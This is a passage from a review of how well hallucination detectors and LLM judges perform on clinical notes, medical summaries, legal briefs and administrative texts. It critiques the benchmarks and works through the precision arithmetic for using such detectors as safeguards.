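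There is little evidence from clinical documents. Heydari and Alavi (2026) screened about 1,200 records for *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* and kept 21, of which only five were empirical studies. None of the five tested a detector against clinicians on patient notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites an earlier review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions or populations used to develop it.

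### Clinical inference as a source of false alarms

An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. The note usually follows the SOAP format: the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the doctor's assessment and the plan. Much of a good note goes beyond what anyone said aloud, so a detector that checks each statement against the transcript will flag a lot of ordinary medical reasoning.

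*Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 study by the vendor Augnito, measured this effect. A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts covering several specialties, and two versions of an LLM judge checked every claim. The strict version marked a claim as hallucinated unless someone had explicitly said it. The corrected version accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable inferences, and could look up terms in medical references.

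| Assessor | Average share of claims marked as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Strict judge | 35.2% |
| Corrected judge | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

If the annotators were right, at most 30% of the strict judge's flags were correct, and the judge flagged at least 28% of the claims the annotators accepted. In the paper's main example, a man has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The strict judge flagged "emesis" because the transcript had "vomiting", and lisinopril because the transcript had the brand name, Zestril. It also flagged the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor had never named but was plainly investigating.

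The study compares only average rates, so the corrected judge and the annotators could have flagged largely different claims despite the close match between 9.1% and 10.4%. In the paper's example, the patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a packet a day for a year, and nobody had mentioned how many cigarettes he smoked. A more lenient judge might easily pass this error because the invented quantity looks like a routine translation into medical language. The paper also lists two genuine hallucinations that both judges caught in this example, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note.

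Text written by people can trigger the same false alarms. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of cancer research, not patient records. Ten language models wrote scientific summaries of papers on prostate cancer. For comparison, the team used 121 plain-language summaries of cancer papers, written by people for the public. Five of the ten models then split every summary into facts and checked them against the paper's title and abstract, so these models judged some of their own summaries. A fact counted as hallucinated if at least three of the five rejected it. The hallucination rate was 9.6% for the model-written scientific summaries and 40.6% for the human-written plain-language ones.

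Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers' rate is high mainly because the writers added context and explanation for lay readers. This is plausible, since a sentence explaining what the prostate does would help a patient but would be missing from an abstract for oncologists. A writer with the full paper could also use details that the abstract leaves out. But the panel could not separate harmless additions from errors, so the share of each is unknown. The comparison is also poor evidence that models are more faithful than people, because the author, the audience and the set of papers all differ. It does show that text that may be largely correct can have a high "hallucination rate".

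### LLM judges and radiologists

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, tested LLM judges on the kind of summary a radiologist might read before interpreting an abdominal CT scan. Six language models summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients in Moscow, each record 2,000 to 4,600 words long. Eighteen radiologists took part in assessing the 180 summaries, with three reading each one and agreeing on whether it contained a hallucination. Six LLM judges then answered the same yes-or-no question.

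The study measures agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 1 for identical rankings. For hallucinations, W ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the six judges and two versions of the prompt. The scale is easy to misread, because its chance level depends on the number of raters. With only two sets of ratings,

W = (1 + r) / 2,

where r is the rank correlation between them. If the study compared each judge with the radiologists' consensus in this way, unrelated ratings would give a W of about 0.5, and only two of the twelve results were higher than that. The same judges did better on broader qualities. The best reached 0.76 for a summary's relevance and 0.73 for its completeness.

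The judges made mistakes in both directions, as these four cases from the study illustrate:

| Patient's record | Summary | Judge's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes four packs a day; nothing about alcohol | Smokes four packs a day and abuses alcohol | Nothing unsupported | Missed hallucination |
| Abdominal pain, nausea and weakness | Shortness of breath, cough and fever | Unsupported | Correct flag |
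| Squamous cell carcinoma of the lung | Non-small-cell lung cancer | Unsupported | False alarm, since the first is a type of the second |
| Chest X-ray dated 4 April 2025 | The same X-ray and date | No such X-ray in the record | False alarm |

The false alarm about lung cancer is another case of clinical inference, but the one about the X-ray is a reading error. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to look for hallucinations in medical text. That advice may be too broad, because their judges were compressed models with 20 to 33 billion parameters, running on two consumer graphics cards, and larger models may do better. A single verdict per summary is also a crude measure, because a judge and a radiologist can both answer "yes" because of different sentences.

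An LLM judge's agreement with clinicians on overall quality is not good evidence that it can detect hallucinations, because an overall score doesn't show which claim is wrong. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge that scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it took 22 seconds per summary instead of about ten minutes.

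### Checking summaries against the patient's record

VeriFact has the strongest results on model-written text. Its judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compares each statement with facts retrieved from the patient's record. Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from two summaries of each hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by a model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling the statements, with three judging each one. The majority label became the reference, and extra reviewers judged the statements on which the three had no majority.

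| Text | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference | Average agreement between two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Model-written, whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Doctor-written, single claims | 64.9% | 73.3% |
| Doctor-written, whole sentences | 66.8% | 66.6% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check such text. The two columns are not directly comparable, though, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. On model-written claims, pairs of clinicians disagreed 11.5% of the time. In a two-to-one split, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 17% of claims must have had such a split if no claim received three different labels. One clinician in three is outvoted each time, so the average clinician agreed with the majority on about 94% of claims. That is better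 than VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences, level with VeriFact. (It slightly flatters the clinicians, whose own votes count towards the majority.)

Most of VeriFact's mistakes on model-written claims were about whether the record supported the claim. Few came from confusing "not supported" with "not addressed", since merging those two labels raised its agreement with clinicians only from 88.8% to 89.3%. Agreement is also a poor measure of how many unsupported claims VeriFact caught, because most claims were supported and a lenient checker would agree with the clinicians on all of those.

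Agreement on model-written claims rose from 70.9% when VeriFact retrieved five facts per claim to 88.8% when it retrieved fifty, with all other settings the same. Many of the extra mistakes with five facts were probably false alarms, because the search had not retrieved the supporting line for the judge. Agreement was still rising at fifty facts, the most that the team's hardware could handle.

VeriFact scored lower on doctors' summaries partly because the doctors knew things that were missing from the dataset's notes. Merging the two negative labels raised VeriFact's agreement on the doctors' claims to 79.2%, still well below its result on model-written text. Chung and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall in the same way when a doctor edits a model's draft and adds their own knowledge.

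*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) instead organises the record as a graph that links a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. For each sentence, the system retrieves the related part of the graph, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model checks the sentence against it. In a test on 1,103 sentences from the hospital summaries of 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the statements that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of its flags were right (F1 0.83). Two prompted methods without the graph caught 84% and 85% of errors, but only about half of their flags were right. The comparison is loose because their scores cover all errors, not just contradictions.

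A language model injected the errors in this test, and the labels came from the model's own record of its changes. Ye and colleagues report that a manual review of a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels. But the detector had been trained on other errors injected by the same model. Training a detector this way produced near-perfect scores on HaluEval but much lower scores on natural errors.

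Ye and colleagues also ran CuraView on natural output from the medical model Meditron-7B. CuraView flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in summaries for 25 patients. No physician checked these flags, so the figure is neither a hallucination rate nor a measure of accuracy. It is also open to doubt because CuraView classed 38 of the 45 flagged sentences as invented facts, a type of error it identified with an F1 of only 0.11 in the main test.

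In one of the paper's examples, CuraView flagged a correct statement that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but the procedure records did not list it. CuraView also missed an error of emphasis, where the altered summary called a patient's chest pain "severe" and the original did not.

### How often clinicians disagree

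The labels in these studies come from people who often disagree, especially about possible errors. Chung and colleagues found 34% agreement on possibly unsupported claims in model-written summaries. Agreement was similar, at 31% to 33%, for whole sentences and for doctors' summaries.

Stenzl and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa among their human experts was 0.43 for scientific summaries and for human-written plain-language summaries, and 0.36 for plain-language summaries written by models. Among the five LLMs, it was 0.40. Agreement between the LLM panel and the human panel was higher, at 0.67, perhaps because combining votes cancels some individual mistakes. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the voting rule with the highest agreement of several tried, which required at least four of the five models to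 accept a fact.

Specialists can also want different things from the same document. Borisov and colleagues found that radiologists who mainly see cancer patients expected a summary to list past treatments and tumour markers, while those who read preventive scans considered these details redundant. Some wanted a list of the patient's medicines and others did not. Such disagreements affect judgements of omission more than judgements of hallucination, because they concern what belongs in the summary.

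A detector's disagreement with one clinician is therefore weak evidence that the detector is wrong. A hospital that tested detectors against a single reviewer's labels could reject a good detector or accept one that matches that reviewer's labeling habits.

### Measured omission rates

The best figures for omissions come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. They had GPT-4 write notes in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each using 25 consultations, most of them mock. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors compared the note with the transcript, looking for sentences with no basis in the consultation and for relevant statements the note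 had left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Only 17% of omissions were major, a much smaller share than for hallucinations, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. Even a perfect hallucination detector would have found only 23% of the errors that could have changed a patient's care.

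Error counts differed widely between workflows. With one structured prompt, the 25 notes contained nine hallucinations, four of them major. When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, there were 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A later version had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The 1.47% rate therefore averages over good and bad prompts, and a hospital's own rate could be several times higher or lower. In another experiment, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

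Thirty percent of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note denied something relevant from the consultation. Most of these were in the plan, where they could mislead whoever carried it out. Asgari and colleagues did not test an automatic detector, but CuraView's F1 for identifying negation errors was 0.15, which suggests that such errors are hard to classify. CuraView may have flagged some of them under another label.

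Detectors can do well at finding omissions when someone first decides what the summary must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital patient, and several language models voted on whether a discharge summary included each one. The models' vote agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This task is easier than finding a hallucination because the models look for a known fact in a short summary, rather than searching a long record for evidence that may not exist. But clinicians have to select the key facts for every patient, which limits the method's use in routine work.

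### Using a detector to correct summaries

A detector that makes many errors may still improve a text if another model uses its flags to revise it. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, using summaries written for patients from doctors' accounts of their hospital stay. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary. The clinicians followed Hegselmann and colleagues' labelling rules, which allow summaries to include general medical advice.

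| Method, using Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision guided by matching medical terms | 25 |
| Revision guided by a prompted LLM | 22 |
| Training on revisions guided by matching medical terms | 15 |
| Training on doctors' own summaries | 57 |

Asking the model to revise its work without a detector did not reduce hallucinations. The prompted detector reduced them from 29 to 22, a drop small enough to be chance. The drop to 15 after training is more convincing, and the trained model doesn't need a detector when it writes. Training on doctors' summaries almost doubled the number of hallucinations, probably because the model learned to add unrecorded details, as doctors do from their own knowledge.

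The improvement after training was also limited to one kind of error. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions of the source stayed at 8. The detector used in that training matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source. It can detect a disease that doesn't appear in the source, but it is unlikely to detect when a summary gives the wrong result for the right test.

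## What has been measured in legal and administrative documents?

Language models are good at checking a legal claim against the court opinion it cites when they are given the opinion. On a benchmark of synthetic claims, the best of seven models was 97% accurate and accepted only 3.5% of the unsupported claims. But when models had to find the opinions themselves, only 41% of the flags raised by the model with the highest recall were correct. On chats about consumer law, two ready-made detectors raised more than two false alarms for every hallucination they found. A lookup in court records finds most invented cases without a detector. None of these studies tested a detector on the letters, summaries or reports that public offices write.

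### Three kinds of legal error

A Georgia trial court's order denying a new trial in a murder case cited five cases that do not exist. It also contained three invented quotations and five citations that did not support the points they were cited for. According to AI Productivity's *AI-Hallucinated Case Citations End Up in Georgia Supreme Court Order*, the errors came from the prosecutor's draft, and nobody noticed them until the case reached the state's Supreme Court.

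Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to find because a citation states where the case is published. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter. If there is no case there, or a different one, the citation contains an error.

Checking that a cited case exists does not catch a real case that fails to support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) gives an example from Westlaw's AI research tool, which wrote that Alaska's Supreme Court had rejected damages for emotional harm without physical injury, and cited *Chizmar v. Mackie*. In that case, the court actually reversed a lower court's ruling that had rejected such damages. Searching the opinion's text is enough to catch an invented quotation, but to catch this error someone has to read the opinion or give its text to a detector.

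A brief can also make a bad argument with sound citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Every sentence in such a brief may be true and supported, so even a perfect hallucination detector could pass it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes. Models also relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, can catch those.

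Courts now see such errors often. Hicks cites the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it almost tripled in eleven months. Charlotin generally counts a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, which leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Fabricated citations are the most common type of error in these cases, according to Social Science Space, but they are also the easiest to prove.

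### Looking up the citation

CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, can match a citation against more than 18 million others. The user also has to compare the names. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that address, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

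Finding a case in a legal database is good evidence that it exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A search of CourtListener did not find 2,854 of them, or 10%. Most of these used identifiers from Westlaw or Lexis, two subscription databases. At that rate, a tool that flagged every citation it could not find would wrongly flag about five in a brief with 50 real citations. A lawyer with a subscription could quickly confirm that those citations were real, but people representing themselves often have no access.

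Comparing names can cause false alarms too. LawSites tested a citation checker for *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), and the checker rejected a real case because the citation abbreviated "United States Department of Justice". The reviewer preferred such false alarms to missed fake cases. The checker did not cover statutes, regulations or journal articles.

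### Checking a claim against the opinion

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models can tell if a real court opinion supports a claim. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided. For example, a parenthetical might say that the court held a terroristic threat to be a bailable offence. Lawyers can be reprimanded when a citation does not support the phrase attached to it, as happened to a law firm mentioned in Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026).

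PARCEL contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions by New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, using real parentheticals as examples. It then altered those claims with the full opinion in view, producing 1,698 that the opinion contradicts and 849 that have no basis in it. Seven models received the full opinion and one claim at a time, and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found". The last three columns show how often each model accepted an unsupported claim as supported.

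| Model | Accuracy | All unsupported claims | Contradicted claims | Claims with no basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

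On average, the models rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims. All seven models accepted claims with no basis in the opinion more often than claims the opinion contradicted, and Llama did so more than ten times as often. A model can reject a contradicted claim after finding one conflicting passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to reject a claim with no basis.

Accuracy also depended on how the language model had altered the claim:

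| Alteration | Accuracy, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 93–100% |
| The outcome reversed, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 91–99% |
| A name swapped for another in the same opinion | 80–98% |
| The majority's holding credited to a dissent, or the reverse | 77–98% |
| An argument added that the court never discussed | 66–93% |
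| A plausible detail added, such as the length of a sentence | 45–97% |
| A precedent added that the court never cited | 24–95% |

Confusing the majority with the dissent is an error especially characteristic of legal documents. Both appear in the opinion, but only the majority's words are binding, so the model has to keep track of which judge is writing. Added precedents would be easy to catch with a text search, which would show that the opinion never mentions them.

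Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, because there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote would have been wrong on the 158 claims that at least four models got wrong. Its accuracy would have been about 95%, slightly lower than that of Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### What PARCEL's synthetic claims leave open

The best score in Demir and Canbaz's test may be too high. They used Gemini 3 Flash to extract parentheticals from real briefs, and apparently also to write the claims. The same model scored highest and accepted almost every supported claim. Its own paraphrases of an opinion may have been unusually easy for it to recognise.

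Other scores may be too low, because some of the labels are debatable. The labels follow from the instructions given to the model that wrote the claims, and Demir and Canbaz do not report that lawyers checked the labels. In one example, a decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim described this as a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The section prohibits this, but the opinion doesn't say so, so PARCEL labels the claim unsupported. Many lawyers would accept the claim.

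Three quarters of the claims in PARCEL are unsupported, whereas lawyers mostly cite cases that do support their claims. Kimi K2 Thinking wrongly rejected about 1% of supported claims, which hardly matters in PARCEL. But if only 2% of the claims in a set of briefs were unsupported, roughly a third of the claims the model rejected would in fact be supported.

It is also unclear how well the models would do on natural errors. A model that misreads a case will usually write something that fits the rest of its argument, and detectors in other fields have done much worse on natural errors than on injected ones. Demir and Canbaz also left out decisions that triggered the model's safety filters, such as those with detailed accounts of killings or sexual violence, although appeal courts regularly handle such cases.

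### When the detector has to find the opinion

PARCEL always gave the models the right court opinion. Liu and colleagues tested the harder task of checking a passage from a brief when given only its citations. Their dataset has 1,300 excerpts, of which 1,000 come from the older appeal briefs, half of them with injected errors. The other 300 are statements that language models wrote when asked what real cases had decided. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

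Each model had up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and take notes. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a similar limit. The table gives recall for three of the six models on the 390 test excerpts.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation that does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
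| Case name that does not match the citation | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated content of a real case | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| **Precision, all types** | 41% | 76% | 17% |

The models found most of the errors that a lookup can find. Page numbers were much harder to check, partly because free copies of opinions often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, and a better model could not solve this without access to better records.

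Citations missing from CourtListener explain few of the false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 such citations, all unaltered. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 11%. GPT-5 therefore flagged 33 of these citations, compared with the roughly 385 false flags implied by its precision. Most of the rest presumably concerned quotations, page numbers or the content of a case.

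Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Liu and colleagues corrected the labels for these before calculating the scores.

GPT-5 also missed errors for reasons unrelated to law. Of the 49 misses implied by the reported percentages, 18 happened because it ran out of steps and 15 because it made a mistake such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and each excerpt contains about 3.5 citations. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take about 440 steps, and the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations.

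Real filings with known errors would be a better test than documents with injected errors. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a checker that its developers tried on 26 such filings, which took about eight minutes each. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

### Detectors on legal chats

Ready-made detectors perform poorly on the parts of a legal text that are not meant to come from a source. Anaokar and colleagues compared HHEM and LettuceDetect with their own system, HalluDetect, on 115 conversations between legal experts and an Indian consumer-law chatbot. The conversations averaged seven turns and four hallucinations.

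| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% | 43% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% | 46% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 81% | 65% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% | 69% |

LettuceDetect's larger version had an F1 of 79% on RAGTruth, the kind of text it was trained on. Here, the smaller version flagged polite phrases and questions to the user, such as whether they had evidence for their complaint. Both ready-made detectors also flagged common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicines. If about 28% of the turns contained a hallucination, flagging every turn would give almost the same scores as these detectors, so their scores may mean very little.

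HalluDetect's severity ratings made it more precise, but it still produced false positives and false negatives. It flagged an email address the user had supplied earlier in the conversation, and it missed an invented street address for an Air India office in Bangalore.

The comparison may favour HalluDetect. According to the main text, the annotators used HalluDetect to flag hallucinations when they labelled the conversations, but an appendix describes the labels as the experts' own work. If the annotators started from HalluDetect's flags, they would have been more likely to overlook the errors it missed, which would raise its measured recall.

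### Swapped names in contracts

A detector can get a high score on legal text if the test errors are easy to find. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, convert the source, the question and the answer into graphs, in which relations link names, dates and amounts. They then calculate

score = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP,

where EG is the share of the answer's names, dates and amounts that also appear in the source or the question, RP is the share of its relations that do, and α is usually about 0.7. A low score suggests a hallucination.

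HalluGraph's AUROC was 0.94 on questions about leases and 0.84 on questions about court opinions, an average of 0.89. But Noël and colleagues made many of the false answers by swapping names, for example "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC". EG falls if the new name is nowhere in the source, and EG alone had an AUROC of 0.87.

A more realistic error would be saying that the landlord must pay the tenant's rent. Both parties appear in the lease, so EG would be 1 and only RP could reveal the mistake. RP alone had an AUROC of 0.65. The sources were also short, at about 500 to 650 words. An ordinary entailment model did nearly as well on the leases (0.92), but much worse on the court opinions (0.69).

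### How often legal systems make mistakes

The number of errors a detector has to find depends on the system that wrote the text. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only cases that do not exist or have the wrong name. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

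Systems that search legal sources before answering also make errors. Noël and colleagues cite an error rate of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools, from the same study as the *Chizmar* example. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows two of the systems, both of which use keyword search. The last column is the share of answers that would contain an error if errors occurred independently.

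| Model and source | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GDPR | 10.6 | 4.6% | 30% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 46% | 70% |

GPT-5's errors were spread across its answers almost as evenly as if they had occurred at random. Half of its 30 faulty answers about the GDPR contained a single unsupported claim, which a score for the whole answer could easily miss. Llama's errors were more concentrated, so discarding its worst answers would remove a larger share of its errors.

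The rates are uncertain. Das and colleagues report that 8.3% of GPT-5's answers on the civil code had an unsupported or contradicted claim, but that 16.6% had a contradicted claim. The second figure cannot be larger than the first if both come from the same labels, so they may come from two different checking tools. No expert reviewed the individual verdicts.

Hallucination rates also depend on the questions. A few of the original questions contained a false premise, such as one about how the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public register, which it does not require. A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, and a much larger share of these had false premises. GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate on the original civil code questions, with hallucinations in 8% of its answers, but its rate rose to 34% on the new ones. GPT-4 with the same search method had a rate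 of only 10% on the new civil code questions.

### Evidence from public offices

The closest figures for administration come from the 106 of the 317 questions that Das and colleagues wrote from the point of view of a civil officer, about compliance and the duties of institutions. On these, GPT-5 with the keyword search hallucinated in 23% of its answers about the GDPR and 3.5% of its answers about the civil code, but the second figure is only one answer out of 29. These are error rates for systems that answer questions, and they do not show whether a detector would have caught the errors.

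Emery and colleagues tested detectors on summaries of government reports by pairing summaries with the wrong reports. An official is unlikely to make that mistake, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors work on real administrative documents.

Public bodies have published hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes that fake citations have come from district attorneys and judges as well as private lawyers. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct invented references in a report for the Australian government. A search of library catalogues can reveal an invented book or article, just as a search of court opinions on CourtListener can reveal an invented case.

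Detecting whether a model wrote a document is a different task from detecting hallucinations, and not a reliable substitute for it. The Stanford researchers found that one detector of AI-written text flagged between 10% and 98% of the same court complaints, depending on its settings. Even a correct result would not show which statements in a complaint were false.

Much administrative writing also contains claims that no single passage can support. Suppose a model summarises 400 responses to a public consultation and writes that most residents opposed a new road. A detector that retrieves the 50 most relevant passages might find many that oppose the road and mark the claim as supported, even if 250 responses were in favour. To check the claim, someone has to classify and count all 400 responses.

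## Can a detector with these error rates serve as a safeguard?

A detector with the error rates measured so far can help a person decide what to check, but it is not accurate enough to approve or reject documents on its own. If 2% of the claims in a report are wrong, and a detector finds 70% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct claims, only one flag in eight marks an actual error. In a small trial with clinical summaries, doctors corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, so it is also uncertain how much flags help reviewers. Current rules on AI oversight, medical software and court filings leave people responsible for errors, whether or not a detector flagged them.

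### One flag in eight

In a report with 60 claims and an average error rate of 2%, an average of 1.2 claims are wrong and 58.8 are correct. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, about what the best probe from Obeso and colleagues achieved on long text, would flag about 0.8 wrong claims and 5.9 correct ones, so only about one flag in eight would mark a real error. In many benchmarks, near 50% of the claims are wrong, and about seven in eight of the same detector's flags would mark real errors.

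| | 2% of claims wrong | 50% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in the report | 1.2 | 30 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 0.84 | 21 |
| Correct claims flagged | 5.9 | 3 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 8 | 7 in 8 |

If p is the prevalence, r the recall and a the false positive rate, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × a).

At a prevalence of 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.4% for half of the flags to be right.

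The flags are still informative. A flagged claim is about six times as likely to be wrong as the average claim, and only 0.7% of the unflagged claims are wrong. If errors are independent and a reviewer corrects every error the detector flags, the share of reports with at least one error falls from 70% to 30%.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low precision on real documents. The team used language models to proofread 1,000 human-written radiology reports. With a single prompt, the system flagged 191 reports, and physicians confirmed an error in 12 of them (6%). The team then divided the work into three steps. A small model extracted the findings and conclusions, a stronger model listed possible errors, and a further prompt re-examined each one. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of which had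 a real error (16%). Nobody checked the unflagged reports, so the recall is unknown.

Low precision can be acceptable if checking a flag is cheap. Kim and colleagues assume that a radiologist's time costs $4.74 a minute. If each flagged report took a minute to check, the three-step system would cost about $30 in radiologists' time for each error found.

Agreement between flags can help a reviewer decide which to check first. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest involved differences between sources or guideline versions. Of the items flagged in all four arms of the experiment, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

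### Four ways to use a detector

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what happens after it raises a flag.

| Use | Most serious mistake | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block any report with a flag | Flagging a correct claim, which holds up the whole report | About 96% recall and 96% precision for reports like the example |
| Make the model leave out flagged claims | Flagging a correct claim, which removes it | Precision above 50% if losing a true claim is as harmful as keeping a false one |
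| Mark passages for a reviewer | Missing an error, if the reviewer checks only the flags | High recall, and enough precision for the reviewer to keep checking |
| Select documents for an audit | Missing one kind of error consistently | Moderate recall and precision, plus random checks of unflagged documents |

If used to block reports, the detector in the example would stop more than 99% of entirely correct ones, because it would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm among 60 claims. The 96% figures in the table are for a detector that wrongly blocks at most 5% of correct reports and lets an error through in at most 5% of all reports. That detector would need a false positive rate below 0.1% per claim.

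*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking whole summaries with flagging individual sentences in five kinds of medical summary. GPT-5 had labelled 4% to 9% of the sentences as hallucinated. The paper used labelled examples to set thresholds so that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries would contain a hallucinated sentence that the detector missed. To meet that standard, blocking rejected 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without a hallucination, while flagging marked 8% to 24% of the sentences. Blocking may suit a narrower rule with few false alarms, such as one that stops a letter if a dose differs from the prescription.

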